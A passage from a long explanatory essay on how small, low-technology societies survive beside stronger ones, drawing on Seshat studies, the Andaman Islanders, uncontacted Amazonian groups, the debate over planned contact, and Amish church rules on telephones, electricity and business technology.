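War alone does not seem to start the process. On his blog, Turchin argues that competition between societies weeds out those whose members cannot cooperate or adopt useful innovations. But he notes that constant fighting between villages in New Guinea and the Amazon did not produce large societies there. He thinks war produces them only under certain conditions, including advances in military technology. This qualifies Schmookler's parable, in which one aggressive tribe is enough. Small societies can apparently fight one another for a very long time without any becoming a state, as long as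 none gains a lasting advantage.

Another analysis of Seshat, *Rise of the war machines*, found that military technology advanced with world population, connections between regions, and enabling innovations such as ironworking and horse riding. A state's own population, territory and government played no major role. This helps explain how Ethiopia could acquire modern rifles and why a well-run but isolated society could still fall behind.

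The main weakness of this work is its data. Historians have to turn patchy and disputed evidence into codes a computer can compare, and for many early societies there is no evidence either way. In 2021 the journal *Nature* retracted a paper on religion by some of the same researchers. They had treated missing evidence of moralising gods as evidence that people did not believe in them, and critics showed that the main result depended on this choice. The retraction does not refute the findings about war and farming, but it shows that the way researchers fill gaps can change a result.

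There are also fewer independent cases than polities, because successive dynasties in one river valley inherit one another's fields, weapons and officials. Other tests often reuse the same records. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature*, a review of the field, found that six of the eight quantitative studies of social complexity used Seshat. *The two types of society* largely replicated earlier patterns with a different method of grouping societies, but its data also came from Seshat.

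### When competing societies can coexist

If competition favours strong states, one state might eventually absorb the rest. *Survival of the Weakest* (Levine and Modica, 2022) uses a mathematical model to find out when this happens. In the model, two societies have the same technology, and each has one piece of land, a military elite and a commercial elite. In an "extractive" society, the military elite holds power and takes a large share of the commercial elite's wealth. In an "inclusive" society, the commercial elite holds power and gives up less.

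An elite occasionally considers attacking the other society or, if under occupation, rebelling. It weighs the likely gain against the losses from fighting, and chance also affects the decision. A successful attack puts both pieces of land under one ruler, and a successful rebellion separates them again. Serious wars are rare in the model, so Levine and Modica look for the arrangement in which the two societies spend nearly all their time.

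Whether a low-technology society can persist alongside a high-technology one depends on outsiders who can interfere with the two societies but are hard for them to reach. The leading example is England after about 1400. Its navy could carry troops to the Continent, while continental armies had great difficulty crossing the Channel. Such outsiders help rebels against an empire and make it harder for one society to conquer the other.

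In Levine and Modica's model, one extractive state usually ends up ruling everything when outsiders are weak. When outsiders are strong, the two societies remain separate, and the kind of society that lasts depends on fortifications. Strong walls let a small force hold off a large one, which favours extractive societies. When cannon make walls less useful, defence takes more effort. A commercial elite that keeps most of its wealth has good reason to make that effort, so two inclusive societies can last side by side, although an extractive society would usually beat an inclusive one in a direct contest. Levine and Modica use this result to explain why Europe stayed divided while China became a lasting empire after the Mongols had weakened the outsiders around it.

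The model suggests that a barrier can protect or endanger a small society, depending on whom it keeps out. Bass Strait protected the Tasmanians, but a sea around a region with several societies also keeps out anyone who might stop the strongest from conquering the others. A society is best placed when it can interfere with its neighbours but they cannot easily interfere with it, as was true of England. Low-technology societies are rarely in that position and are more likely to benefit from rivalry between stronger powers. Thailand, for example, lay between British Burma and French Indochina, and each empire had reason to keep the other out.

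Levine and Modica assume equal technology, so their results apply only loosely to societies with very unequal technology. A strong outsider may stop a rival from taking a weak people's land and then take that land for itself.

### Foragers and farmers in Stone Age Europe

Levine and Modica cite the view of Samuel Bowles and Jung-Kyoo Choi that farming was at first less productive than foraging and spread because farmers had "formidable military technology". If so, foragers should have disappeared soon after farmers arrived.

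Ruth Bollongino and colleagues found otherwise in *2000 Years of Parallel Societies in Stone Age Central Europe* (2013). They recovered mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit from their mothers, from the remains of 25 individuals in the Blätterhöhle, a cave near Hagen in western Germany. Some lived before farming reached the region about 7,500 years ago. The others lived between about 6,000 and 5,000 years ago, when farmers had been there for well over a thousand years.

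The researchers also measured forms of carbon, nitrogen and sulphur in the bones, which reflect what people ate. The later remains came from two groups of people who used the same cave for their dead. One had eaten farmers' food, including meat from grazing animals, and carried a mixture of maternal lineages. The other had lived largely on freshwater fish and wild food, and carried only maternal lineages typical of Europe's earlier foragers. Bollongino's team concluded that descendants of the foragers had kept their way of life for about 2,000 years after farmers arrived. Some women from forager families had apparently joined the farmers, but there was no sign of women moving the other way.

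This is strong evidence of long coexistence in one place, but a single cave cannot show how common it was. Maternal DNA also cannot trace men who moved between the groups. Mark Lipson and colleagues (2017) examined DNA from across the genomes of four of the later individuals and found some farmer ancestry even in the one with a fisher's diet, so the two groups were never fully isolated from each other.

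The technology gap was not very wide either. The foragers and the farmers both used stone tools, and the farmers had no state to raise an army. Early farmers preferred deep, easily worked soils, while the cave lies at the edge of wooded uplands with rivers full of fish. The foragers may have lasted because they lived on land and food that the farmers did not much want.

### When European superiority began

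In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), the international relations scholar J. C. Sharman challenges the view of many historians that European states developed superior guns, forts and drilled armies by fighting one another, then used them to dominate other continents from about 1500. He argues that hardly any of these armies went overseas. European expeditions before the late eighteenth century were usually small, and private adventurers or trading companies ran many of them.

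Sharman argues that Europeans in Asia and Africa depended on local allies and often had to accept the authority of local rulers. They could hold ports and sea lanes partly because the great land empires cared much more about land. When Europeans challenged a major power on land, they often lost. The English East India Company went to war with the Mughal Empire in the 1680s and had to beg the emperor's pardon and pay a fine. The Chinese commander Zheng Chenggong expelled the Dutch from Taiwan in 1662. Sharman dates general European superiority to the industrial age.

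The Americas fit Sharman's argument less well. Spain overthrew the Aztec and Inca states in the sixteenth century, and Ertan and colleagues note that both lacked steel weapons. Sharman puts more weight on epidemics and on the conquerors' many Indigenous allies, who did most of the fighting in Mexico. Levine and Modica take the older view, which credits better ships, navigation and cannon. They date the first global empires to the conquests of Malacca in 1511 and Mexico in 1521. The two views are partly compatible, since Europeans could be ahead at sea long before they were ahead on land.

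If Sharman is right, the Asian empires that long survived beside Europe were not yet weak, so their survival does not show that a weak society can last next to a strong one. Europe gained a large military advantage over most of Asia and Africa only around 1800, and most of the colonies Europeans took there were independent again by the 1970s. The colonisation data fit this timing, since Europeans took 54 of the sampled countries between 1842 and 1937, compared with 39 in the previous 380 years.

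### Disease, absorption and chosen change

The colonisation study measures the diseases that kept Europeans out, but not those that Europeans brought. By some estimates, epidemics, war and forced labour had killed about 90 percent of the people of the Americas by 1600. An epidemic makes a society easier to conquer whatever its weapons, so some of the apparent effect of poor technology may be due to a lack of earlier exposure to smallpox.

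Using present-day countries as the unit also hides many peoples. The Tasmanians fall under Australia and the Mapuche under Chile. New Zealand's colonisation is dated to 1840. Other Polynesians had already taken the Moriori's islands by then, but a study of European empires does not count that conquest. Seshat is similarly limited here, because the researchers used it to explain how complex societies grew, not to follow what happened to the simpler ones nearby.

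The date a society was colonised also doesn't show how much of it survived. Jacob Hariri's study of precolonial states, in the abstract quoted on Blattman's blog, distinguishes countries strong enough to resist from those that colonisers ruled through existing governments. People in the second group lost control of their affairs but might keep their courts, languages and farms. A study that records only whether Europeans took over groups them with people whom settlers killed or drove away.

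Changes that people chose are even harder to count. Japan and Thailand appear in the data as countries that escaped colonization, although both built railways and modern armies. None of the eight countries that avoided both European and other foreign rule kept the technology it had in 1500. The data cannot show whether societies changed because they were forced to or because they wanted to, a question that Schmookler also left open. They also leave out the smallest societies, because Ertan and colleagues included only countries with more than half a million people.

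## The Andaman Islands and Amazonia: peoples left alone by law

Some peoples too small for those datasets still avoid regular dealings with any state. They live in groups of a handful to several hundred people, and none could stop an army as the Mapuche once did. They remain apart partly because their land is hard to reach and partly because governments protect their isolation by barring outsiders. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from the Andaman Islands, which India governs, and the Amazon.

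### Four peoples of the Andamans

The Andaman Islands, in the Bay of Bengal, come close to a natural experiment. When Britain colonised them, four related peoples lived there by hunting, fishing and gathering. Three of these peoples came into regular contact with outsiders at very different dates, and the fourth never has.

| People | Start of regular contact | Early figure | 2001 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
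| Great Andamanese | 1858 | 3,500 to 5,000 (1858) | 43 | 44 |
| Onge | 1887 | 672 (1901) | 96 | 101 |
| Jarawa | 1998 | about 200 (1981) | 241 | 380 |
| Sentinelese | none | 117 (1901) | 39 seen | 15 seen |

Most of these numbers come from the Census of India's *Enumeration of Primitive Tribes in A&N Islands*, and the 2011 column comes from the website Indian Tribal Heritage. The early figures are estimates.

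The Great Andamanese, a group of ten tribes, fared worst because Britain opened a prison colony on their land in 1858. According to the Minority Rights Group, fighting with the colonists killed some of them, and pneumonia, measles and syphilis later killed more. Only 625 were left in 1901, 90 in 1930 and 24 in 1971. By then India had moved the survivors to tiny Strait Island. Just over 50 are alive today, and they depend on the government for food, shelter and clothing, according to Survival International, a London organisation that campaigns for Indigenous peoples' rights. The group has barely persisted, and only in the first sense.

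The Onge lived on Little Andaman, further from the colony. They fought the British at first, and a punitive expedition killed 70 of them, about a tenth of the tribe. Relations became friendly in 1887, after officials took several Onge to the colonial capital, Port Blair, gave them presents and let them go. Their population still fell, from 672 in 1901 to 250 in 1931, according to census figures given by Cultural Survival, another Indigenous rights organisation. It has stayed near 100 since the 1970s.

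The Jarawa avoided or attacked settlers until the late 1990s. In 1996 villagers found a Jarawa youth named Enmei with a broken leg, and doctors in Port Blair treated him for several months before he went home. Groups of Jarawa then began coming out of the forest unarmed, and according to the census, friendly contact began in August 1998. For the 2001 count, officials photographed each person to avoid counting anyone twice as the Jarawa moved camp. They counted 241 people. By 2011 there were 380, and Vajiram IAS, an Indian exam-preparation site, gives a more recent figure of 514.

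Better counting may explain some of that rise, but the Jarawa have clearly not collapsed as the Great Andamanese and the Onge did, despite a measles outbreak in 1999. They met outsiders when vaccines and antibiotics existed, and they kept a reserve of about 740 square kilometres. Contact therefore does not always destroy a people, though the Jarawa have had less than thirty years of it, and the Onge were still declining after seventy.

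Population counts for the Sentinelese, who live alone on North Sentinel Island, are very unreliable because officials counted only the people who came down to the beach. In 2001 one boat party saw 31 people and another saw 39. Present-day estimates mostly run from 50 to 200. Counts in these islands vary widely even where officials can interview people. The recorded number of Shompen on Great Nicobar, further south, fell from 398 in 2001 to 229 in 2011. So nobody knows whether the Sentinelese population is growing or shrinking. Observers have seen children and healthy-looking adults. Some Sentinelese evidently survived the tsunami of December 2004, since a man aimed an arrow at the Coast Guard helicopter that came to check.

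In 1880 the Sentinelese briefly experienced the harm that contact did to their neighbours. A British officer, Maurice Vidal Portman, took an elderly couple and four children from the island to Port Blair. All six fell ill and the two adults died, so he sent the children back with presents. Nobody knows whether the children carried an infection home.

Four peoples make a small sample, and they differed in more than the date of contact. The British wanted the Great Andamanese's land for its harbour. North Sentinel has no harbour, covers only about 60 square kilometres and lies behind coral reefs. The Sentinelese have fared well partly because few people had any use for their island.

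### India's rules and the people who broke them

India's main law protecting the islands' tribes is *The Andaman and Nicobar Islands (Protection of Aboriginal Tribes) Regulation, 1956*. It allows the islands' Chief Commissioner to declare land where tribes live a reserved area and to ban outsiders from entering without a pass. Outsiders also need permission to trade or acquire land there, and police can arrest suspects without a warrant. A notice of April 1957 listed all of North Sentinel as reserved. Today the reserve also includes the sea for five kilometres around the island. The original maximum penalty was a year in prison, a fine of 1,000 rupees, or both. An official notice to tour operators, carried by the local news site Andaman Sheekha, now warns of up to three years in prison and a fine of up to 10,000 rupees.

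Under the Regulation, the Chief Commissioner can redraw a reserve's boundaries, and can allot land inside it to outsiders if he considers that to be in the public interest. The 1957 notice also reserved Great Nicobar, where the Shompen live, but the Indian government now plans a large industrial port there.

For about forty years, the law kept settlers and traders away while the government itself tried to make contact, sending parties to North Sentinel with coconuts and other gifts. In 1974, one party with a film crew left a doll and a live pig on the beach. The Sentinelese speared both and shot a film-maker in the thigh. But their refusal of outsiders has not been absolute. In 1991, some islanders waded out and took coconuts from the visitors' hands. Survival International's *Just for fun* describes trips to see the Sentinelese and the Jarawa as a treat for visiting dignitaries, and credits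 local activists and Survival's own campaign with stopping them. The visits to North Sentinel ended by the late 1990s, when officials could see from the Great Andamanese and the Onge that friendly contact tended to harm the people contacted.

Since then the policy has been to patrol the surrounding sea and stay off the island. In 2006 the Sentinelese killed two illegal fishermen whose boat had drifted ashore while they slept. In November 2018 they killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary who had paid fishermen to smuggle him past the patrols. The islanders had first driven him off with arrows, but he went back. Police arrested the people who had helped him, but did not try to punish the Sentinelese and left his body on the island. In March 2025 another American landed for a few minutes, left a can of Diet Coke and a coconut, and met nobody. Police arrested him two days later.

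Patrols can keep away trawlers and tour boats, but these cases show that one determined person in a small boat can get through. Any virus Chau carried could have infected the islanders, whatever his intentions. The islanders' habit of attacking visitors has probably protected them as much as the law has, because it keeps encounters short and discourages others from coming.

### How many isolated groups there are

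Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (October 2025) has the largest count, with at least 196 groups in ten countries. All but nine live in the Amazon. Brazil has 124, Peru 28, Colombia 18 and Bolivia 13, with a few more in Venezuela and Ecuador. (The national figures add up to slightly more than the total because some groups cross borders.) The other nine live in Paraguay, India, Indonesia and West Papua.

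This estimate comes from Survival International, an advocacy organisation, although its researchers have worked with neighbouring communities for decades. In 2000 it counted about 70 groups. The count has risen because monitoring has improved and growing pressure on the forest has brought more people into view, not because isolated groups have multiplied. For Brazil alone, *Genetic insights into the peoples who shaped the American continent* (2026) gives about 114 registered groups, which is close to Survival International's figure. Academic estimates for the whole Amazon are often much lower, at 30 to 50 societies. Part of the gap is due to definitions, because Survival International counts separate groups of one people and accepts traces such as footprints and abandoned shelters as evidence.

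The Mashco Piro of Peru, at about 750 people, are probably the largest group on the list. Others have only a few survivors. All of them know that outsiders exist, and most have steel or iron tools, which they trade for, steal or find. The Sentinelese hammer arrowheads out of metal from shipwrecks. These groups have low technology, but a few machetes can change it a good deal.

Many of these groups probably descend from people who had contact with outsiders and then withdrew. Rubber companies enslaved and killed huge numbers of Amazonian people around 1900, and some who escaped went to the headwaters and stayed there. This is withdrawal as Schmookler described it, into the land least useful to anyone else.

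### Why first contact kills

The explanation starts with group size. In 1957 the statistician Maurice Bartlett compared measles outbreaks in 19 towns in England and Wales. He found that cities of more than about 250,000 people always had some cases. Towns of 10,000 or more had regular outbreaks with gaps between them, and smaller places had measles only when somebody brought it in. An Amazonian village may have fewer than 200 people. When measles arrives, it infects nearly all of them within weeks, runs out of new people to infect and disappears.

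People who survive measles are immune, but their children grow up without being exposed to it. Once the last survivors have died, the group is as vulnerable as if it had never had measles. A people who had an epidemic in 1900 could therefore have no protection in 1970.

In a large town, most people who catch measles are children, whose parents have already had it and can look after them. In an isolated village, children, parents and grandparents all fall ill at once. Nobody is well enough to hunt, dig manioc, carry water or keep a fire going, and mothers cannot feed their babies. Measles and influenza often lead to pneumonia, and a weak, hungry patient is less likely to survive it. Some people run to relatives in another village and take the infection with them. A second disease may arrive before anyone has recovered from the first.

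Researchers disagree about whether inherited weakness adds to this. Native Amazonians have unusually little genetic variety, including in the genes that help the immune system recognise germs, so a germ that spreads well in one person may spread well in everyone. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* contrasts theories of innate susceptibility with an older theory that puts much more weight on war, killing, poor sanitation and falling birth rates. The answer matters for policy because treating pneumonia and feeding patients would not change any inherited susceptibility.

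*Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) suggests that care and circumstances matter a great deal. The researchers searched ethnographies and news reports and found 117 epidemics in 59 Amazonian societies between 1875 and 2008. Measles, influenza and malaria caused three-quarters of the epidemics, which together killed more than 11,000 people. The typical epidemic struck a population of 180 and killed 32. The average death rate was 25 percent a year, but rates ranged from under 1 percent to 97 percent.

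Death rates fell with time since peaceful contact, roughly following the curve

y = 0.26 e^(−0.036x)

where y is the share of the population that an epidemic kills in a year and x is the number of years since contact. At contact the expected loss is 26 percent. It halves about every 19 years, to 13 percent after 19 years and 6.5 percent after 38. Epidemics also became less deadly as the calendar advanced, whenever contact had taken place. A model with both trends predicts that a first contact in 1963 would kill 24 percent, and one in 2015 would kill 10 percent.

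The fit is loose. Each curve on its own explains only 19 percent of the variation, and the sample has four epidemics after 2000, two of them hepatitis outbreaks, which seldom kill. The figure for 2015 is therefore an extrapolation from much older cases. But death rates fell within a few decades, much too fast for people's genes to have changed, and many Amazonians seem to respond normally to measles vaccine.

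### How far populations fall, and how they recover

Survival International states that disease typically kills more than 80 percent of a newly contacted people in the Brazilian Amazon. Repeated epidemics explain much of the difference between that figure and the average of 25 percent per epidemic. Six average epidemics in a row, with no births in between, would leave 18 percent of the original population. The Nambikwara of western Brazil lost 90 percent of their people between 1948 and 1956, according to figures in *The Articulation of the Indigenous Peoples of Brazil*. Violence and the loss of hunting land add to the deaths, and few records separate the causes.

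Hamilton, Walker and Kesler (2014), in *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America*, studied census records for the 238 contacted societies in Brazil. About a third of the records were detailed enough to show a crash, and in three-quarters of those the population fell by more than 80 percent. In 24 societies with good figures for the first twenty years after contact, populations fell by an average of 43 percent and reached their lowest count after about nine years.

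Much of the loss had already happened before peaceful contact. For 22 societies, the researchers had population estimates from an average of 45 years earlier, and those populations were 5.5 times as large as the ones that officials or missionaries eventually met. People who were still officially isolated had been dying in raids by settlers and from infections that spread from neighbouring villages.

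Most of the surviving populations were growing again within ten years, commonly at about 4 percent a year, which doubles a population in 18 years. Epidemics mostly kill the very young and the very old, so most of the people left are of an age to have children. Some of the apparent growth, however, came from other groups joining them. Half of the societies had fallen to 108 people or fewer at their lowest count. In simulations of the century after contact, a group of two people almost always died out, a group of more than 500 almost never did, and groups of around 15 gained the most from anything that reduced deaths.

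These figures cover only peoples who survived long enough to be counted in a census. About three-quarters of the societies known in Brazil at the time of European colonisation no longer exist, and none of them is in the data on recovery. The rapid rebound is real, but a group entering contact today cannot know whether it will be among those that recover.

### The dispute over planned contact

Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, FUNAI, used to send teams into the forest to attract isolated groups with gifts. It stopped in 1987 after too many people died. Since then it has tried to protect isolated groups' land and has made contact only in emergencies. Peru and Colombia have similar policies, and the United Nations supports this approach.

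The anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill challenged this approach in a 2015 editorial in *Science*. The next year, they and the ecologist Dylan Kesler published their evidence in *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?* (Walker, Kesler and Hill 2016). They argued that leaving people alone makes sense only if those people can survive alone, and that nobody had checked whether they could. They used satellite images, which *Remote sensing and conservation of isolated indigenous villages in Amazonia* (Walker, Hamilton and Groth 2014) had recommended because they are cheap and, unlike low-flying aircraft, do not frighten anyone.

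Many isolated groups cut and burn small patches of forest for gardens, and the clearings are visible from space. Walker and his colleagues measured the clearings of eight groups over 10 to 14 years and assumed about nine people per hectare of productive garden. One group in Acre, in western Brazil, had roughly 50 hectares and 400 people and was expanding. The other seven had between 2.6 and 13.3 hectares, which suggests fewer than 120 people each, and showed no sizable growth. Walker and his colleagues called these seven critically endangered.

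They recommended that governments leave growing groups alone and watch them by satellite. If a group is not growing, they recommended that the government make contact if it can do so properly, and otherwise strengthen protection and prepare for contact. Proper contact means providing doctors, interpreters, vaccines, antibiotics and food, keeping a team there for years, and giving the group immediate legal title to its land.

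Hill was on the scene within weeks of several first contacts and had seen the effects of both providing such care and stopping it. In 1978 missionaries and anthropologists gave antibiotics to a newly contacted band of 25 Aché in Paraguay and fed the sick, and only one person died. A missionary family stayed with another Aché group of 35 from 1979, and nobody in the group died as a result of contact. Missionaries also looked after the Yora of Peru well for up to six months, but then went on leave, and dozens of people died within a few weeks.

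Both sides can cite those cases, which show that most deaths after contact are preventable but also that a lapse in care of a few weeks can be disastrous. A government would have to keep a medical team in remote forest for years, through budget cuts and changes of minister, and few have shown they can. Walker and colleagues themselves describe health care in remote parts of the Amazon as underfunded and meager.

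The satellite evidence is also weaker than the word "extinction" suggests. Seven groups that are not visibly growing may be stable, as most populations of foragers and small farmers must have been for most of their history. To exclude false signals, the team discarded clearings of a single pixel, about 0.09 hectares, and such a filter could also hide some real gardens. People who gave up gardening to hunt and gather would vanish from the images altogether. Still, a lone village of 40 people has little margin for bad luck. It may run short of marriage partners, and one raid could finish it. (If Henrich is right about Tasmania, it may also struggle to keep up its harder crafts.)

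Later images strengthened the case for leaving the largest group alone. Walker, Flinn and colleagues (2023), in *Remote sensing evidence for population growth of isolated indigenous societies in Amazonia*, found that the Acre group had spread to at least four clusters of longhouses and probably numbered 500 to 1,000. Its cleared area was growing by 17 percent a year. No human population grows that fast through births, so each person must also have been clearing more land, perhaps because the group had more steel tools. The researchers call the result "tentative empirical support" for no-contact policies. They are less hopeful about small groups, since one village on the Peruvian side of the border had left no trace in five years of images.

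Defenders of no contact mostly appeal to these peoples' own choice. Survival International says that isolation is a decision they have made, usually after terrible experiences, and that outsiders have no right to overrule it. Hill and his colleagues reply that in their interviews after contact, people unanimously said that they had stayed isolated mainly out of fear of slavery and extermination, and that they wanted steel tools and new opportunities. But Wamaxuá Awá, whose first contact was in 2009, told the group that he would advise his uncontacted relatives to stay in the forest because there was nothing for them outside. This testimony cannot settle what people still in the forest want, since all of it comes from people who left and survived. Fear is also a good reason to choose isolation if the danger is real.

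The history of the Juma in Brazil supports each position in part. Isolation did not save them in 1964, when gunmen working for local colonists killed at least 60 and left only a handful alive. American missionaries made contact with survivors in 1967 and brought disease. In 1998 FUNAI moved the last six Juma more than 500 kilometres away instead of securing their land, and two of the older ones died there. The others returned home in 2013. Aruká, the last Juma man, died of COVID-19 in 2021, leaving three daughters. The Juma needed help long before anyone offered it, and the help they eventually got was very different from what Hill recommends.

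In practice, the two sides disagree mainly about whether a government should seek out a small group that has not asked for help. Walker, Kesler and Hill accept that if people refuse peaceful contact, governments should protect their land instead, and their opponents accept emergency treatment when a sick group comes out of the forest. In 2014 about 40 Txapanawa, fleeing attacks in Peru, approached a village in Acre, and early reports suggested that medical teams had prevented any deaths. The argument for seeking out a group is strongest when miners or loggers are about to reach it anyway. But a government able to keep a medical team there for a decade could probably also have kept the miners out.

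### What protection depends on

Logging is the most widespread threat in Survival International's survey, affecting nearly 65 percent of the groups. Mining affects more than 40 percent, drug gangs more than 30 percent, and missionaries more than one in six. Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025) puts the share affected by extractive industries as a whole at 90 percent. Survival International also warns that nearly half of the groups could disappear within ten years if nothing changes. That forecast rests on the campaigners' judgment of how severe each threat is, but the threats themselves are well documented. In 2024 dozens of Mashco Piro came out onto a riverbank in Peru a few miles from logging concessions.

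A state can protect isolated people's land only once it admits that they live there, and their existence is easy to deny because they hide. In 2007 Peru's president, Alan García, claimed that environmentalists had invented uncontacted Amazonians to block oil drilling. Brazilian officials under Jair Bolsonaro, president from 2019 to 2022, suppressed evidence of an isolated group in the Ituna Itatá territory so that ranchers could use the land. In 1998, by contrast, Brazil recognised the Massaco territory for an isolated people before any outsider had seen them. Of Brazil's 124 isolated groups, 88 now live on land with at least some recognition as Indigenous territory and 36 on land with none.

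Legal recognition of a territory does not keep intruders out unless somebody patrols the boundary. The Yanomami territory in northern Brazil has had full legal status since 1992, yet thousands of illegal gold miners worked there during Bolsonaro's presidency, and troops and police began removing them only in 2023, under his successor. The isolated Yanomami, fewer than 100 people, have lived 15 kilometres from the nearest mine, and miners have reportedly killed some of them. PBS's *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* (2025), an Associated Press report, describes roads, miners and traffickers closing in on such groups far from effective state protection. Roads may do the most lasting damage, because they make it easier for other outsiders to come.

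The average benefit of legal recognition is uncertain. Kesler and Walker (2015) pointed out in *Geographic Distribution of Isolated Indigenous Societies in Amazonia* that nobody had tested whether Brazil's territories protected isolated groups, partly because nobody knew exactly where the groups were. Governments also tend to reserve land that is remote and in little demand, so a reserve may look effective when remoteness is the main thing protecting the group.

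These laws are unstable. Brazil's Supreme Court ruled in September 2023 that Indigenous peoples could claim land even if they were not occupying it when the constitution took effect in October 1988. That December, Congress wrote the 1988 cut-off into law anyway, and the two have continued to dispute it. The cut-off is especially hard on isolated groups, who cannot document where they were living in 1988. In September 2025, a Peruvian government commission voted against creating a reserve at Yavarí Mirim, in the border region with the world's densest concentration of isolated groups. But in a judgment published in March 2025, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that Ecuador had failed to protect the isolated Tagaeri and Taromenane.

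The state can also intrude. At least 38 groups, including the Shompen, face government-backed roads, dams, railways or other projects. These countries have the higher authority Schmookler hoped for, but it answers to voters and companies who may want the land. The people it is supposed to protect do not vote, sue or speak to journalists, so others have to act for them, usually neighbouring Indigenous communities. In Acre, some neighbours leave out machetes and axes, and even plant gardens, hoping the isolated group will take those instead of raiding their houses.

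North Sentinel has nearly every advantage for staying isolated. The island is small and ringed by reefs, it contains nothing that a company badly wants, its inhabitants drive off visitors, and one government controls the sea around it. Few Amazonian groups have more than one or two of these advantages. Their forests hold timber and gold, and their hunting grounds may cross a border between two states with different policies.

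Protected isolation is also recent. Brazil stopped seeking contact in 1987 and India about a decade later. The Mapuche lost their self-government after more than 250 years, so forty years is too short to show that a policy will last.

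## The Amish: limiting technology inside a modern state

The Amish of North America live among people with far more powerful technology, with no sea, mountain range or police patrol to separate them. An Amish carpenter in Ohio may pass a smartphone shop every day. If he doesn't buy a phone, it is mainly because he and his neighbours promised as young adults to live by their church's rules.

The Amish descend from the Anabaptists, a Christian movement that began in Switzerland in the 1520s and baptises only people old enough to choose. They started moving to Pennsylvania in the first half of the eighteenth century. They refuse to fight in wars, speak a German dialect at home and travel by horse and buggy. Donald Kraybill, a scholar of the Amish, told Michigan Public (2013) that they see life on earth as a journey to heaven, and fear that people who get too involved in the world may not complete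 it.

### How a church district decides

The church district, a congregation of 20 to 40 households, makes most decisions about technology. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania counts 3,285 districts in North America (*Amish Population Profile 2026*). They have no central authority, so practices differ, as Kelly found on his visits (*Lessons of Amish Hackers*, 2010). For example, Amish and similar congregations argued for years about milking machines, and only some accepted them.

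Each district has an Ordnung, a largely unwritten set of rules on dress, tools and conduct. Members review it twice a year and are supposed to be in agreement before they take communion together. The congregation nominates ministers from among its ordinary members, then chooses between the nominees by lot. A baptised member who breaks a rule can confess and stop. One who refuses may be excommunicated and shunned, so that even relatives limit their dealings with him.

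Often a member starts using a new device, usually for work, before the church has any rule about it. Other members watch how it affects him and his family. If nothing seems to go wrong, the church may come to accept it without a formal decision. If the ministers are worried, they talk to him and to other members, and the church may forbid the device or allow it only in certain places.

The media scholar Lindsay Ems spent three years studying Amish settlements and interviewed about 30 of their leading members. In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Ems reports that people cared far more about what a device would do to the community than about how it worked. Much of the control was informal. Leaders taught young people the reasons for the limits, members judged new devices by their earlier decisions about older ones, and using a device properly was part of being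 recognisably Amish.

Many Amish churches distinguish between using a technology and owning it. Most Amish may ride in a car but not own or drive one. "Not using cars is a way of keeping us together," a woodworker named John told the New York Times, in an interview quoted on the blog Amish America. Car owners can easily work, shop and make friends fifty miles away, which is harder for people who have to plan each trip, pay a driver and usually share the ride. The arrangement depends on other people having cars. Amish America reported that Amish crews planning five months of rebuilding in North Carolina after Hurricane Helene needed drivers.

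### The telephone and the electric wire

Some Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones in the early 1900s. Around 1910 the church decided against having them in homes. People remembered gossip on shared lines as one reason, and a telephone also let neighbours talk without visiting. The quarrel contributed to a split in which about a fifth of the members left. But families still needed to call doctors and vets, and by the 1930s the church tolerated shared telephones in small outdoor sheds, where families could make calls without having a telephone interrupt dinner.

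Mobile phones are harder to limit in this way because they are private and go wherever their owner goes. In one settlement Ems studied, about 100 construction crews left for work each day and needed to make calls on the road. Ministers worried that private texting would help people have affairs and that smartphones would expose them to pornography. The settlement adopted the "black-box phone", a landline telephone wired to a box that connects to the mobile network and takes its power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. It is awkward to carry, cannot send texts or reach the internet, and belongs to the whole crew, who can hear every conversation.

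The ministers hoped this would make personal mobile phones unnecessary. Yet Ems often met people who owned one although their church forbade it, including a minister with a smartphone and a Facebook account. She thinks such cases show that members have room to adapt, and are not simply hypocrisy. The cases also suggest that a ban on phones is harder to enforce than a ban on cars, since everyone in a district knows who keeps a car but can easily overlook a phone in a pocket.

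The churches restricted electricity according to its source. By about 1920 the Lancaster Amish had decided against connecting to the public grid, though they accepted batteries. A battery runs a few things and then needs charging, while a grid connection makes it easy to add any electrical appliance, which later included radio and television.

The decision came under pressure in the 1960s, when dairies began requiring farmers to chill milk in large refrigerated tanks. A farmer who refused could lose his buyer. The church let farmers run the cooling equipment with diesel engines, and Amish mechanics used similar engines to compress air for saws, drills and kitchen mixers. Some churches now also allow solar panels, which supply current without a wire from outside. But a large enough set of panels and batteries can run almost anything the grid can, so the old rule limits less than it once did.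 A church that accepts solar power therefore has to decide which appliances to allow.

### From farms to businesses

The Young Center estimates that there were 421,200 Amish adults and children in North America in June 2026, almost 60 percent of them in Ohio, Pennsylvania and Indiana. Families have five or more children on average. At least 85 percent of the children join the church as young adults, and few outsiders join.

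According to the Young Center, the Amish population doubles about every 20 years. Its figures show growth of 32 percent from 2017 to 2026, which implies a doubling time of about 22 years. Amish America's *The Amish Population Has Grown Over 130% Since 2000* (2025) implies about 21 years over a longer period. Growth in the latest year was only 2.5 percent, and at that rate doubling would take 28 years, but a single year's estimate is too rough to show a slowdown.

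This growth has made it difficult for the Amish to remain a society of farmers. A couple with six children cannot divide a 60-acre farm into six working farms, and land near the older settlements is expensive. Some families move. The Amish founded 43 new settlements in the year to June 2026, and the Young Center lists affordable farmland as one reason for such moves. Others stay and find different work. In most large settlements, only a minority of households now live mainly by farming, and the rest depend on carpentry, furniture-making, shops or factory jobs. Peaceful Societies' *Amish Adopt, but Question, Modern Technology* (2017) links the shortage of land to young people's growing use of computers and smartphones.

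Business owners face pressure to adopt new technology because their customers and suppliers choose how to communicate. Ben, a deli owner in Lancaster County who kept his accounts with pencil and paper, told Michigan Public that he would love to have accounting software. A furniture maker whom Ems met risked losing his customers when they moved their ordering online. He found a service that turns emails into faxes, so he could answer them without using the internet. Other firms use the Classic Word Processor, a computer that a Mennonite designed in 2005 for "plain people". It handles documents, spreadsheets and invoices but has no internet connection, sound or games.

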